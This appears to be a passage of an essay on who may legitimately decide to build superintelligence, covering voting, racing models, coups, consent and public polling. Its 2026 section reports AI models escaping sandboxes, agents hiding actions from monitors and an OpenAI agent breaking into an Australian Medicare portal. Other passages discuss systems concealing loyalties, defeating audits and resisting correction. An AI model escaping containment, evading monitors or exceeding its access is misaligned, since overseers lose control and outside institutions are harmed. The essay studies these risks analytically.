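| Half of each developer's errors are shared | 28% | 5.1% |
| All errors are shared | 10% | 10% |

If all errors are shared, the vote achieves nothing. Even in the middle row, nearly all of the remaining 5.1% comes from the shared mistake. Adding more voters of the same kind would not remove it, but adding voters who tend to make different mistakes might. This is a good reason to include outsiders, even if they are no better at judging AI than the developers. Bostrom and colleagues add that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who never developed the technology because they thought it was a bad idea, which biases the result towards approval.

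Still, the curse is an argument for deciding together, and a group can do that without being legitimate. A secret vote among five unelected chief executives would also bring the risk down to 0.9%. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule that the tallest member of the group decides alone, which has no claim to fairness but would cut the risk from 41% to 10% in this example. The American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA had no mandate from voters either. Their moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the next year, where scientists agreed on safety guidelines.

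Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether everyone affected by a decision should have a vote. In their example, three agents could carry out a project that would affect millions of people. Two of the agents approve of it, but almost all of the millions are opposed. Giving the millions a vote seems morally better, but it improves the decision only if their judgement is reasonably good or their errors differ from the agents' errors.

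Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. If the system is safe and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, giving each of them a veto would block it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Someone who fears extinction would not weigh the two errors equally, because people can reconsider a system they wrongly rejected but cannot undo extinction.

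Deferring to the group can also silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most of the others with access would presumably have voted against releasing them. An employee who exposed a dangerous project at an AI company would likewise be acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that Ellsberg's leak might be justified if the public is counted among the voters, and the same argument might justify the employee's.

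A national law can restrain a rash company, but where no international law applies, the unilateralist's curse still applies among states, and the country with the most optimistic regulators goes first.

### Racing

Real developers make honest mistakes, but they also want to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster.

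Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and that all have chosen the same *s*. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and it gains *s* × *e* on average whenever it wins in a rival's place. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, which gives

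s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With *µ* set to 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

Legitimate institutions could reduce both enmity and the number of teams. A treaty could merge several projects into one. Enforceable limits on what the winner may do would lower enmity, because a team that stands to lose only some profit has less reason to cut corners than one that expects to live under its rival's rule. In the model, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.2 eliminates the risk when there are five teams.

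But the formula contains no term for a team's right to build. Five elected governments that dread one another's success would take as few precautions as five companies that do. Openness, which most accounts of legitimacy require, can even increase the risk. With two teams at enmity 1 and *µ* at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn how capable both are, because the leading team then takes risks whenever its rival is close behind. This result concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it is not an argument against telling the public about accidents or failed safety tests.

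Additional competitors make disaster less likely if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

Every race in the model ends with somebody building the AI, so the model cannot represent a decision not to build it. The model also has no regulator, though a reader proposed adding one in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion. A regulator that could enforce a safety level of 0.9 would hold the risk to 10% however many teams took part, but it would have to measure safety, and nobody yet knows how to do that for superintelligence. The discussion also includes the objection that teams need some safety just to make a system that works in the real world. That is true of faults that appear early, but it gives less protection against a system that behaves well until it is strong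 enough to resist correction.

### Would preventing coups also prevent AI takeover?

Davidson sees a closer connection between the two dangers. He argues that a misaligned AI system could gain influence by offering ambitious people more power. He compares this to the Spanish conquistadors, who, as he understands it, divided the peoples they meant to rule. If institutions reliably stop people from seizing power, the system has much less to offer them.

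He also thinks that anyone attempting a coup would do things that help a misaligned system. Plotters might train the system to conceal its loyalties and defeat audits, put it into the armed forces without proper safeguards, or carry out its plans without fully understanding them. The possibility of a human takeover also makes racing more tempting, since the winner could dominate everyone, including its rivals. In the racing model, that means higher enmity.

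Several precautions therefore work against both dangers. Audits can check whether a model is loyal to an executive or has goals that nobody intended. Good security stops people and AI systems from tampering with a model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Clear rules for military AI make it harder for generals or machines to exceed their authority.

One objection is that a successful human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race that causes most of the risk. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value but reliably prevent an AI takeover, which would destroy nearly all of it. Then anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover above 10% would have to consider a human takeover an improvement.

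The objection depends heavily on coups going as the plotters intend. Suppose the chance of AI takeover is 20% if nobody attempts a coup, so that the expected loss is 0.2 of the future's value. An attempt that always left the plotter in charge, and ended the danger from AI, would lose only 0.1. But if more than one attempt in nine left AI systems in charge, the expected loss would exceed 0.2. Attempts could easily fail that often, given how much plotters would have to trust the AI systems. A coup in one country might also leave an international race running, and a misaligned system might keep a human ruler in place only for as long as he was useful.

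Davidson accepts that some measures reduce one danger and increase the other. He guesses that a single centralised project would make AI takeover less likely and human takeover more likely. Openness could also do harm if one company could be relied on to win the race and solve alignment, because scrutiny might stop that company from doing so, but he says nobody should trust any company that much.

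His claim that the precautions overlap is more convincing than his claim about the bargain, which he supports with an analogy and a plausible motive but no case of an AI system making such an offer. Preventing coups also would not stop a system from striking a bargain with a legitimate government, perhaps by offering it a military lead over a rival in return for looser controls.

### The case against relying on institutions

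Legislatures are often slow and poorly informed. In 2018 Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could sustain a business without charging users, and Zuckerberg had to explain that it sold advertising. An essay in Prospect (2026) recalls this exchange and questions how such people could oversee AI. When its writer asked chatbots how many legislators had the expertise to question AI companies, ChatGPT named one of the 650 members of the House of Commons, and Claude named four members of Congress. Chatbots are a poor source for such a count, but legislators' lack of expertise predates AI. Before the 2008 financial crisis, few politicians understood the derivatives that brought down the banks.

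The same crisis is a reason not to leave decisions to experts, since the people who understood derivatives worked at the banks that failed. According to Prospect, Robert Dahl's *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) rejected rule by qualified experts, which he called "guardianship", because technical experts don't necessarily have good moral or political judgement and may not be disinterested. AI developers also have less expertise to offer as guardians than nuclear engineers did. Amodei wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

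Dahl's argument shows that experts shouldn't rule alone, but not that elected governments would be more careful. Voters may prefer getting cures and cheap services sooner to another year of testing. Agencies can fall under the influence of the industries they regulate, particularly when they depend on those industries for information and staff. The Prospect essayist complains that American voters chose a president who is mainly interested in beating China and lifting the stock market.

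Governments that answer to voters have raced to build weapons before. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. After war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. Elected leaders had authorised the work, but their approval did not correct the estimate that had led him to join it.

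If nobody can align a superintelligence, public authorization to build one won't make it safe. A legitimate process then improves the odds of survival only if it is likely to forbid building one and able to enforce the ban. Someone who believes alignment is hopeless might reasonably prefer to leave the decision to a timid legislature rather than to an expert agency confident of success.

While a slow legislature deliberates, developers can't build superintelligence if the law requires permission first, but they can continue if the law allows whatever it doesn't forbid. Someone concerned mainly with outcomes therefore has more reason to care about which rule is the default than about how well legislators understand the technology.

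### What the events of 2026 show

OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced systems twice in the second half of 2026, and decided itself when to resume. The August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The company paused again in September after another model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

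During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it made the necessary fixes before resuming training, and that it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

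OpenAI stopped training within days, before a legislature could have held hearings. It also stopped while its rivals were free to continue, which is better behaviour than we would expect under the racing model. But OpenAI set the standard for resuming and judged whether it had met it. It resumed training three weeks before announcing the decision on 23 October, so nobody outside the company could have objected in time. That is a clear failure of accountability, but we can't tell from it whether training resumed too soon.

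The company's handling of a breach in Australia raises similar questions. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to documents tabled in parliament and set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI told the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, in an email to an address meant for public tip-offs. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach two weeks later and said the company had taken "way too long", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

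The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 29 of those days without telling the government. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone, writes Jose in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, though both said they would welcome a law requiring it. By Lazar's standards this is a basic failure, because a government cannot challenge a use of power it doesn't know about.

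A duty to report would have saved about a month, but it would not have stopped the agent or helped OpenAI notice the Medicare breach sooner. The weeks before OpenAI noticed may have mattered more. If it had discovered the breach immediately, which only better monitoring could have made possible, it might have restricted its agents before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

The public authorities were also slow. Their cybersecurity staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard of it only nine days after OpenAI sent it. An accountable government can still be slow, and nine days could be far too long if an AI system were still spreading.

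Australia did, however, respond in ways that no customer or rival company could have. Parliament questioned OpenAI in public, although Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon, who apologised. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. It promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties, and said it would consider making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent its models from causing harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports that the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of testing the models. The government has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

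The Australian government does not plan to introduce its bill until 2027. It also has a reason to be lenient, since it wants AI companies to invest, and OpenAI is helping to build a huge data centre outside Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Australian voters, though, don't seem to be demanding rapid AI development. In an August survey cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

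All these cases come from one company, and none was a catastrophe. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it found largely by reviewing old records. Nobody knows how many similar incidents other developers have missed or kept quiet. Once some countries require reporting and others don't, researchers could compare how quickly companies find and fix such faults under each regime. Even a clear difference would be weak evidence about superintelligence, which might be able to hide its actions from both the company and the regulator.

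## Could public consent justify the risk, and has the public given it?

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, would ban the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The signatories include Steve Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama on national security. People who agree on little else could sign it partly because its wording is loose. It doesn't define how broad the consensus or how strong the support must be, and "the public" could mean Americans or everyone on Earth.

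The ban is "not lifted before" both conditions hold. This wording makes both conditions necessary but doesn't make them sufficient, so a signatory could still oppose the project if both were met.

### Would either condition be enough?

Even if scientists agreed that a new system would reliably do whatever its owners want, anyone who worries about human takeover would also want public support, because the owners could use the system to rule everyone else.

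Voters' enthusiasm for an AI system doesn't make it safer. It also counts for less as consent when scientists are divided over the risk, because people can weigh a risk only if somebody can tell them roughly how large it is. Similarly, a patient who has heard only about an operation's benefits hasn't properly agreed to it.

Scientists might also agree that the risk of extinction was 5%. That would not be a consensus that the project was safe, so the ban would remain even if nearly everyone understood the figure and wanted to go ahead. The signatories therefore don't treat public consent as enough to justify a known and serious danger.

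Public support can also be manufactured. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo remembers people at the company talking about the need to "sell the public on AGI" so that an angry public wouldn't stop them. A good advertising campaign could raise support without teaching people anything about the risk.

### Objections to the statement

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that a ban would need worldwide enforcement, which only a global organisation with essentially unchecked power could provide. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, agreed and described the statement as a call to stop AI altogether. Mowshowitz replied that if those were the only options, Ball and Krishnan were recommending that somebody build superintelligence as soon as it became possible, and that this policy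 would also be unpleasant to endorse.

Another participant pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies, such as medicines, without creating unchecked power. But a bad drug mostly harms people in the country that licenses it, while a lethal superintelligence would harm everyone, so Ball's worry about enforcement is reasonable. It applies to only one way of carrying out the ban, however, and a treaty might not need such a powerful body.

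Ball also complained that nobody had said how the ban would work. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that campaigners against child labour were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Alexander similarly defended the statement as a way to show how many people share a concern before they work out a plan. Ball thought child labour was far easier to restrict, and he has a point, because an inspector can see a child working, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a system is about to become superintelligent.

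His most interesting objection was to the condition that seems most conciliatory, "until proven safe". He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had opposed superintelligence forever, but he couldn't see how research could continue under this condition. If researchers may not build a superintelligence, they can't test one, so the consensus on safety would have to come from theory and from weaker systems, and a temporary ban might never end. Mowshowitz, who signed, doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. But then someone has to decide what level is acceptable, so the safety condition can't be left entirely to scientists.

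One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. Probably none has, but the makers of mobile phones didn't warn that phones might kill everyone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, says it merely requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind can't claim to be imposing that risk unknowingly, because all three signed a sentence in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

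### Can some people accept the risk for everyone?

A surgeon may take a 5% risk of killing a patient who has agreed to the operation. That consent matters because the patient knows the odds, could have refused, and is the person who would die. Nobody could obtain this kind of consent for superintelligence, because eight billion people would each have to agree and a single refusal would end the project.

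Some philosophers therefore appeal to *hypothetical consent*, meaning what people would agree to if they were informed and reasonable. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract, because people aren't bound by terms just because they would have accepted them. Hypothetical consent does seem to explain why a surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim, but in that case nobody can ask the victim, and waiting would be fatal. If a patient has refused surgery, the surgeon can't justify operating by saying that a more reasonable patient would have agreed. Most adults can say what they think about superintelligence, so a theory of what they would say is a poor substitute for asking them.

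Democracies usually settle for the consent of a majority. They put dissenters at risk whenever they approve a power station, raise a speed limit or go to war. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one in 7,000 people alive, and those who would prefer slower traffic have to accept that danger. But nearly everyone benefits from roads, and people who lose a vote on speed limits can campaign for another. A 10% chance of extinction from AI is about 700 times as great as the chance of dying on the roads in a given year, and extinction would leave no one to reverse the decision.

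So a majority may sometimes risk the lives of a minority, but its right to do so is weakest when the risk is large and irreversible. Christiano's limit on majorities supports this conclusion, since killing people takes away every liberty they have, but the limit doesn't set an exact threshold. A rule against imposing any risk of death would forbid roads, and a 10% risk seems far too high, but the range between them is wide.

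The majority can also favor caution. A dying woman might complain that healthy voters who ban superintelligence are taking away her last chance of a cure. Her complaint is serious, but somewhat weaker than that of a healthy person whom a failed launch would kill, because the ban leaves her with an illness she already had. Someone who sees no moral difference between killing people and failing to save them will not accept that this makes her complaint weaker.

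Another problem with a national vote is that Americans make up only about 4% of humanity. A Nigerian would face the same risk of extinction as a Californian, but would have no vote and perhaps a much smaller share of the benefits. When the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, the fallout reached Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, none of whom could vote in American elections. Few people would now argue that the test was justified because Americans had elected the president who allowed it.

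Children make up almost a third of the world's population, and hardly any of them can vote. Parents may agree to a dangerous operation for a sick child, but only for the child's sake. A vote on superintelligence would let adults accept a risk to children partly to lengthen their own lives.

Future people can't consent, and if a failed AI launch kills everyone, they will never exist. Consent is therefore a poor explanation of why losing future generations would be bad. Anyone who thinks that loss would be terrible must appeal, as Parfit did, to the future humanity would lose.

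### Bostrom's argument for building soon

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Without it, everyone alive today will die anyway, at a rate of 170,000 people a day. Superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them and reverse ageing. He therefore rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette, because a player who puts down the gun is safe. He considers only the interests of people who already exist.

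Suppose that someone has *L0* years left without superintelligence and would have *L1* years if it went well. Let *p* be the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Building it now gives that person (1 − *p*) × *L1* years on average, so they gain if

(1 − p) × L1 > L0, or p < 1 − L0 / L1

Someone who expects to live 40 more years without superintelligence and 400 with it would break even at a risk of 90%. Bostrom also starts with 40 years, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the age of a typical person. For life after a successful launch, he uses 1,400 years, the average for people whose death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. The break-even risk is then 97%, but it depends heavily on how many years superintelligence adds. If it added only 20 years to the original 40, the break-even risk would be 33%.

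The 97% comes from comparing only two choices, building immediately and never building. A third choice is to wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom accounts for deaths during the wait by giving everyone a constant yearly chance of dying, which is one in 40 on his figures. The table shows three starting risks at that death rate, on the assumption that five years of research would remove a fifth of each risk.

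| Risk now | Risk in five years | Average years of life if built now | Average years of life if built in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 1,120 | 1,043 |
| 50% | 40% | 700 | 746 |
| 90% | 72% | 140 | 351 |

If the risk is 90%, building now is still better than never building, which would give 40 more years of life, but waiting five years is far better than either. If the risk is 20%, the deaths during the delay would outweigh the gain in safety.

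That last result depends on a simplification that exaggerates the harm of a short delay. The model assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, but Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies about one in 130. Many people alive now are young, and most of their deaths are decades away. With the real death rate, waiting five years in the top row would give about 1,137 years, slightly more than building now. At a 20% risk, another year's delay would have to reduce the risk by about two percentage points to be worthwhile at the model's death rate, but only by about half a point at the real one.

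Bostrom finds that the best delay before launch is usually less than ten years unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. A long wait is unnecessary if research moves very fast, and does too little good if it moves very slowly. If the danger is extreme and research barely reduces it, the best choice in his model is never to launch. The best delay is generally longer for people who care less about the distant future, because they place less value on the centuries to be gained. It is shorter if life after the launch would be much better.

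He also expects safety research to advance quickly once researchers have the actual system to study, and then to slow down. He therefore often recommends building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one version of the model, developers test the system repeatedly and launch earlier or later depending on the results. He adds that such tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on them. His advice also assumes that a company can keep the finished system contained during the pause. The escapes of 2026 are a reason to doubt this, as is the argument that a sufficiently capable system could resist correction.

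Bostrom recognises that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He adjusts for this using a standard measure of risk aversion from health economics, which values each additional year of life a little less than the one before. By itself, that adjustment lowers the simple break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%. It also implies that a typical person would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. Most people are surely more cautious than that, so the model probably still understates how much they would dislike the gamble.

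People would also want different launch dates. Bostrom notes that those who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier one. If success gave everybody 100 years left to live, a child who now has 70 years left would break even at a 30% risk, and a grandparent with ten years left at 90%. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, favours an earlier launch. That follows if the worst off are the old and the ill, but it is less obvious for poor children, who have most of their lives ahead of them.

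The paper had a hostile reception among people who fear extinction. Mowshowitz, in *AI #156 Part 2*, called it "highly disappointing" under the heading "A Very Bad Paper". Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds its support for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. By Bostrom's simple comparison, he should accept a risk of up to 98% because he has perhaps 25 years left, but he plainly does not accept it.

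Some of the hostility concerns questions that Bostrom deliberately set aside. A version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted online opens with a warning that other important factors would affect the best date overall. Bostrom had also planned to analyse the effect on all possible future generations, which could change the answer completely, but he left that for later work that he might never do. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis, found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more.

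Even if Bostrom's arithmetic is right, it shows only that people might benefit from the gamble, not that anyone has the right to take it for them. A surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are, and building superintelligence would be like operating on eight billion patients at once, including those who had refused. Bostrom also assumes that the survivors would receive the cures, but a group that had used superintelligence to seize power could keep them for itself.

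### What Americans say

The poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement comes closest to asking people directly. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults online in late September and early October 2025. Participants first read that "superhuman AI" refers to systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that supporters promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

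Of these adults, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, that figure combines 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, which the institute calls support for the status quo.

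The 64% doesn't quite measure support for the statement, because the safety option didn't mention public support. Tegmark overstated the other figure more seriously when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes people who were undecided or were happy to leave development to normal business processes. The share who accepted either normal business or maximum speed was 16%, which is still a small minority but about three times the 5% he excluded.

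Some of the other results are less informative than they look. People who scored well on a test of what AI can already do were more likely to call extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI (79%, against 48% of low scorers). But the test counted as correct the claims that AI systems can deceive humans and act to prevent their own shutdown, and people who believe those things will naturally be more afraid. Respondents could also support several policies at once, even contradictory ones. Among people who work in AI, 52% backed unrestricted development and an even larger share backed heavily regulated development, so some must have backed both.

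Independent polls in 2026 found a similar wish for caution, but less enthusiasm for stopping. In a late September survey of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026) and 27% thought the pace was about right (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In a Quinnipiac University poll, 30% said American companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a September survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News, most people wanted to slow AI rather than stop it, partly because they thought the country had to compete with China (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

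AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found much the same among 1,007 likely voters in June. A majority preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no regulation. These results are consistent with the institute's 64%, because someone can want better chatbots next year, developed more slowly, and still want nobody to build a superintelligence. But the differences show that a poll about "AI" is weak evidence about consent to superintelligence.

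None of these pollsters asked how large a risk of extinction people would accept, or in return for what. They might find out by naming a probability and a benefit, such as a 5% chance that everyone dies against a 95% chance of curing most diseases within 20 years, then varying both numbers to see where support disappears. The existing polls show that Americans haven't agreed to the risk, but not what terms, if any, they would accept.

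### Extinction, jobs and power

Whether Americans seem to fear extinction more than other harms depends on what pollsters ask. In October, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults which harms carried a "high risk", as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* covers a Reuters and Ipsos survey of registered voters from the same month. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) includes older YouGov polling figures.

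| Poll and question | Extinction or loss of control | Jobs | Concentrated power or wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 2025, in Future of Life Institute: concerned about it | 37% | Not given | 74% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025: a good reason not to develop AI | 66% | 61% | 65% |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, October 2026, in The Pulse of NH: a high risk | 33% | 65% | 54% |
| Reuters and Ipsos, October 2026, in CNA: could happen, or is a threat | 62% | 84% | Not given |

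The Bryson Gillette row mixes two questions, since people considered unemployment as a reason against expert-level AI and the other two dangers as reasons against superhuman AI. The row's three figures are close because a danger can be a good reason for caution without being likely. The ABC poll gives the best comparison because people rated each harm in the same terms. A third of adults, a remarkably large share, saw a high risk of extinction, and twice as many saw a high risk of widespread job losses.

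The ABC question about power was really about economic inequality. The YouGov poll asked about power concentrating in technology companies, and twice as many people worried about that as about the end of humanity. Fear of extinction has probably grown since then. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, though respondents can easily agree that they are "concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen.

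Quinnipiac's pollsters also asked people which of two dangers worried them more. About half (52%) chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The first answer doesn't clearly support the process view, because it covers terrorists and fraudsters as well as dictators, and a person who fears a home-made virus isn't necessarily worried about who has legitimate authority over AI.

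People do seem to care who is in charge of AI, but many distrust the companies and politicians who might be. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. About half of the adults in the ABC poll trusted neither main political party to handle AI. Bryson Gillette found that people most often wanted international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientists to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. This suggests that a process could win public support without putting every decision to a vote.

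Public opinion also changes, and a launch may be impossible to undo. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about extinction rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely moved among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. If one month of favorable polls counted as "strong public buy-in", a government could pick a month when support was high. A more demanding test would require support to last for several years and survive a change of government.

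All these polls were American, so even a clear "yes" would have left out most of the people at risk.

### When companies ask the public

AI companies have run their own consultations. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to test democratic ways of deciding how its models should behave, including organised public discussions. Anthropic's exercise with about 1,000 Americans produced a list of principles that the company used to train an experimental model. Some of the principles, such as the suggestion that AI should be more convenient, were too vague to guide an engineer. The participants were hardly to blame, because the organisers had told them little about what a language model can and can't do.

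Such exercises can still be useful. A company will probably make better decisions about how its chatbot discusses abortion or religion if it has heard from people outside the company. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that more participation of this kind is the right remedy, and would rather make existing government agencies more democratic. Those agencies can order a company to act, whereas OpenAI's participants could only advise, and the company kept every decision about what to release.

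Neither company asked whether it should build more powerful systems at all, and Lovely, Lazar and Pascal all object to that omission. A consultation would come closer to consent if a company asked people that question, explained the danger as its own researchers see it, and promised in advance to accept a refusal. Even then, the company would have consent only from the people it chose to ask.

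## If AI were safe, should humans still govern?

Suppose engineers solve alignment completely, and a benevolent superintelligence takes charge of public affairs and governs better than any parliament ever has. Wars stop, hospitals have enough beds and nobody goes hungry. The system takes no bribes and favours no group. Humanity doesn't face extinction, and no clique controls the system for its own benefit, so a critic of this arrangement would have to object on other grounds.

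No real government resembles this one, but the case shows clearly how the outcome view and the process view differ. Someone who cares about survival and welfare should be glad of such a ruler, while someone who cares about who decides, and by what right, may still object that people no longer govern themselves. People who hold the outcome view can count self-government as one of the good things in life, but they must then weigh it against the others, including the lives that a better ruler would save.

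### The case for letting it rule

Garrison Lovely opposes a general *handover*, which means deliberately giving AI systems authority over society's important decisions. But in Obsolete, he explains why people might want one. If robot surgeons were better than human ones in every respect, it could become unethical to let humans operate. The same might happen with judges, ministers and generals, until leaving people in charge seemed like letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship.

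The argument is powerful because refusing better decisions can kill people. If an AI system with authority over road design, speed limits and vehicle standards could halve the world's 1.2 million road deaths a year, voters who kept human officials in charge would be accepting about 600,000 avoidable deaths a year.

People might hope to avoid this drawback by letting AI advise while humans decide. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but did not let its scores determine sentences. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, so a judge can reasonably think she knows better. But if an AI system made the right decision in 99 cases out of 100 and a human official in 90, an official who overruled the system whenever they disagreed would get 90 right,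 the same as without it. An official who always deferred would get 99 right but would no longer decide anything. To do better than 99, the official would have to recognise the rare case in which the system is wrong.

Defenders of handing government to an AI can draw on several philosophers. Arneson judges democracy purely by its results, so he would not object to a ruler that reliably produced better ones. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if people who obey it do better at what they already have reason to do. A hiker, for example, has reason to avoid avalanches, and she avoids them better by obeying a mountain guide than by judging the snow herself. She needs to know that the guide's clients come back alive, but she doesn't need to follow his reasoning. Even Dahl's case against rule by experts looks weaker when the ruler is an AI, because it relies partly on the fact that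 no group of humans has ever known enough to rule, and Rost points out that a superintelligence might.

### What would people lose?

Some of the usual objections to unelected rulers are weaker against a safe AI ruler. Christiano's objection that some people are treating others as inferiors doesn't apply to an AI ruler that puts no human above another. Estlund's point that people can reasonably dispute who the experts are might matter less after a century of visibly excellent government. Pettit's objection that people depend on the ruler's goodwill would still apply.

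Dean Ball, who criticised the 2025 statement on superintelligence and is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, defends human rule on different grounds. He told an audience at Harvard that humanity's history of building civilisation justifies its continued control, according to *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* in The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine. The Salient finds this unconvincing because he doesn't say what values human control would serve. The argument is also weak because founding a company doesn't earn someone the right to run it forever. A better argument for human rule is that the decisions concern people's own lives.

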